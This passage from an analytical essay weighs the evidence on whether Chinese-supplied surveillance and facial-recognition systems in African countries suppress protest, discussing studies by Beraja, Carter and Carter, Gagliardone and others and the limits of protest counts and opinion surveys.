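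This is the best statistical evidence that facial recognition can reduce protest, but it doesn't show how. Police may have arrested the organisers, or people may have stayed at home because they expected to be identified. Only the second would be a chilling effect. The basic result is barely statistically significant, and Beraja and colleagues do not conclude that China owes its political stability mainly to AI.

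The result may not apply in Africa, because besides cameras, Chinese police had a database with the face of every adult citizen, domestic suppliers nearby and staff to work with the results. Police departments that bought more AI later hired fewer officers overall and put a larger share of the new ones at desks. If cameras without software did not reduce unrest in China, IDS's count of cameras is a poor guide to how much protest the cameras prevent.

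### Chinese supply or local politics

Researchers disagree about how much of the abuse to blame on China. Gagliardone argues that Chinese finance has not made African governments more authoritarian, and that they have mostly used it to pursue their own plans. His main example is Ethiopia, which received almost half of the $6.8 billion he counts in Chinese communications loans to Africa between 2000 and 2016. But the United States was the first to train Ethiopian intelligence officers to tap online communications, in a counterterrorism operation that began in 2002. Ethiopia later bought spyware from European companies and used it against opposition leaders and journalists abroad.

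The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Don't blame China for the rise of digital authoritarianism in Africa* (2021) also objects to treating African governments as passive customers. The article lists other countries that have supplied surveillance tools or influenced their use, including Russia, Saudi Arabia, France, the United States, Britain, Israel and Germany. It calls for country-by-country research into whether Chinese technology causes abuse.

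There is good evidence that domestic politics affects which countries buy surveillance AI. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,636 international deals for the technology, of which Chinese companies made 250 and American companies 215. Autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to buy from China in years of domestic unrest. They did not buy more of other advanced technologies in those years, and their purchases of surveillance AI had not been rising before the unrest. American exports showed no similar bias towards these governments.

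In the same data, strong democracies made the most surveillance AI deals, averaging 18 each, while weak democracies and autocracies averaged between eight and nine. Weak democracies and autocracies stand out because they buy a lot of surveillance AI for countries that import little other advanced technology, and because they favour Chinese suppliers.

A government that faces protests may order new equipment and begin a crackdown in the same year. Carter and Carter's synthetic control estimate of the equipment's effect could then include repression that would have happened anyway. Beraja and colleagues found that purchases during unrest coincided with a wider decline in democratic institutions, as one would expect if a single decision led to both. Carter and Carter allowed for protests and coup attempts, and found that earlier repression in Africa did not predict later deals. These checks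 help, but they would miss a government that changed course and bought the equipment at the same time.

Carter and Carter also believe that Huawei's equipment has a distinctive effect, because repression did not increase with the number of internet or telephone users. But the number of users reflects the size of a country's network, not who built it. To show that Huawei's equipment has a worse effect than its rivals' equipment, they would need similar data on deals with companies such as Ericsson or Nokia.

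The statistics therefore support the view of Gagliardone and the Foreign Policy Research Institute that local politics are important. Similar equipment was followed by more shutdowns in autocracies but not in democracies, and unrest at home made some governments more likely to buy. The results are harder to reconcile with Gagliardone's view that Chinese finance has not increased authoritarianism, since online repression grew in the autocracies that received it. A government that already wants to spy on its opponents can do more of it once a cheap loan pays for the equipment. Gagliardone also warns that Chinese support strengthens governments relative to private companies and civil society, which is worrying even in a democracy.

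### Large protests despite the cameras

People protested in Kenya, Mozambique and Nigeria even though all three governments had spent heavily on surveillance, which gives some reason to doubt that cameras deter protest. Large crowds marched in Kenya in 2024 and 2025, and in Mozambique for three months after the October 2024 election. Nigerians protested against police violence in 2020 and against the cost of living in August 2024.

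These protests show that the cameras have not made mass protest impossible, but they are weaker evidence against a smaller effect. Many of the cameras in Mozambique and Nigeria apparently did not work, and residents of one city may have suspected this because kidnappers ignored the cameras. Kenya is a better test because its system could send live pictures to the police, but the protests there spread far beyond the camera networks in Nairobi and Mombasa.

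The larger difficulty is that people protest more when they have more to protest about. Suppose 20,000 people in a city would normally join a march, and an unpopular tax raises the number to 100,000. If new cameras deter one in ten of them, 90,000 will march. A journalist in the crowd would see turnout four and a half times as high as usual, but not the 10,000 people the cameras kept at home.

Turnout alone, whether high or low, cannot show whether there is a chilling effect. Some Kenyans stopped marching after the abductions began, but President Ruto had also abandoned the tax bill the day after protesters entered parliament, which removed one of their main reasons to march. Exhaustion, rain and bus fares also keep people away.

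### Protest counts and opinion surveys

Carter and Carter did test whether the number of protests changed after Huawei deals, though for a different reason. They wanted to know whether better communications had helped people to organise protests, which governments then repressed. For autocracies with deals of at least $1 million, the estimate was 0.9 fewer protests. The 95 per cent margin of error runs from about 2.9 fewer to 1.0 more:

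−0.94 ± 1.96 × 0.99

The study therefore detected no rise or fall in protest, either overall or in democracies. This counts against a large and general fall, but the study could easily have missed a small one. Because most of the deals were not for cameras, the result also provides little evidence of what a working facial recognition system would do.

Databases of protests usually rely on news reports and count events rather than people, so a gathering of 50 and a march of 50,000 may each count as one. These counts can mislead when surveillance changes the form that protest takes. The Zimbabwean activist who replaced large demonstrations with small ones among trusted friends may have increased the number of events. If 20 gatherings of 50 people replaced one march of 10,000, the count would rise from 1 to 20 while the number of participants fell by 90 per cent.

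Opinion surveys can reach people who stayed home from protests. Afrobarometer, a research network that surveys many African countries every few years, asks people how free they are to say what they think and whether they have joined a protest in the past year. Those who have not can answer that they would if they had the chance, or that they would never do so. An increase in the share answering "never" after cameras were installed would be better evidence of a chilling effect than low turnout at a protest.

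These surveys are too small to detect a modest effect in one city. Nairobi has about 9 per cent of Kenya's population, so a national survey of 2,400 people would include roughly 216 from the capital. If half of them said they felt free to speak, the margin of error for the change between two surveys would be:

1.96 × √(0.25 ÷ 216 + 0.25 ÷ 216) = 0.09, or 9 percentage points

If the cameras made one Nairobi resident in 20 feel less free, the surveys would probably miss it. A bigger change would be hard to attribute to the cameras, because arrests, elections and new laws also affect how free people feel. People who are afraid of the state may also not admit it to an interviewer. Afrobarometer asks respondents who they think sent the interviewer, and some name the government.

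Kenya's plan to add cameras in six towns and cities could make a better study possible. If contractors finish at different times, researchers could compare places that already have the new cameras with those still waiting, using larger local surveys and estimates of crowd size as well as the number of protests. They would need to start before the cameras are switched on, and to record arrests and abductions in each place to distinguish fear of the cameras from fear of the police.
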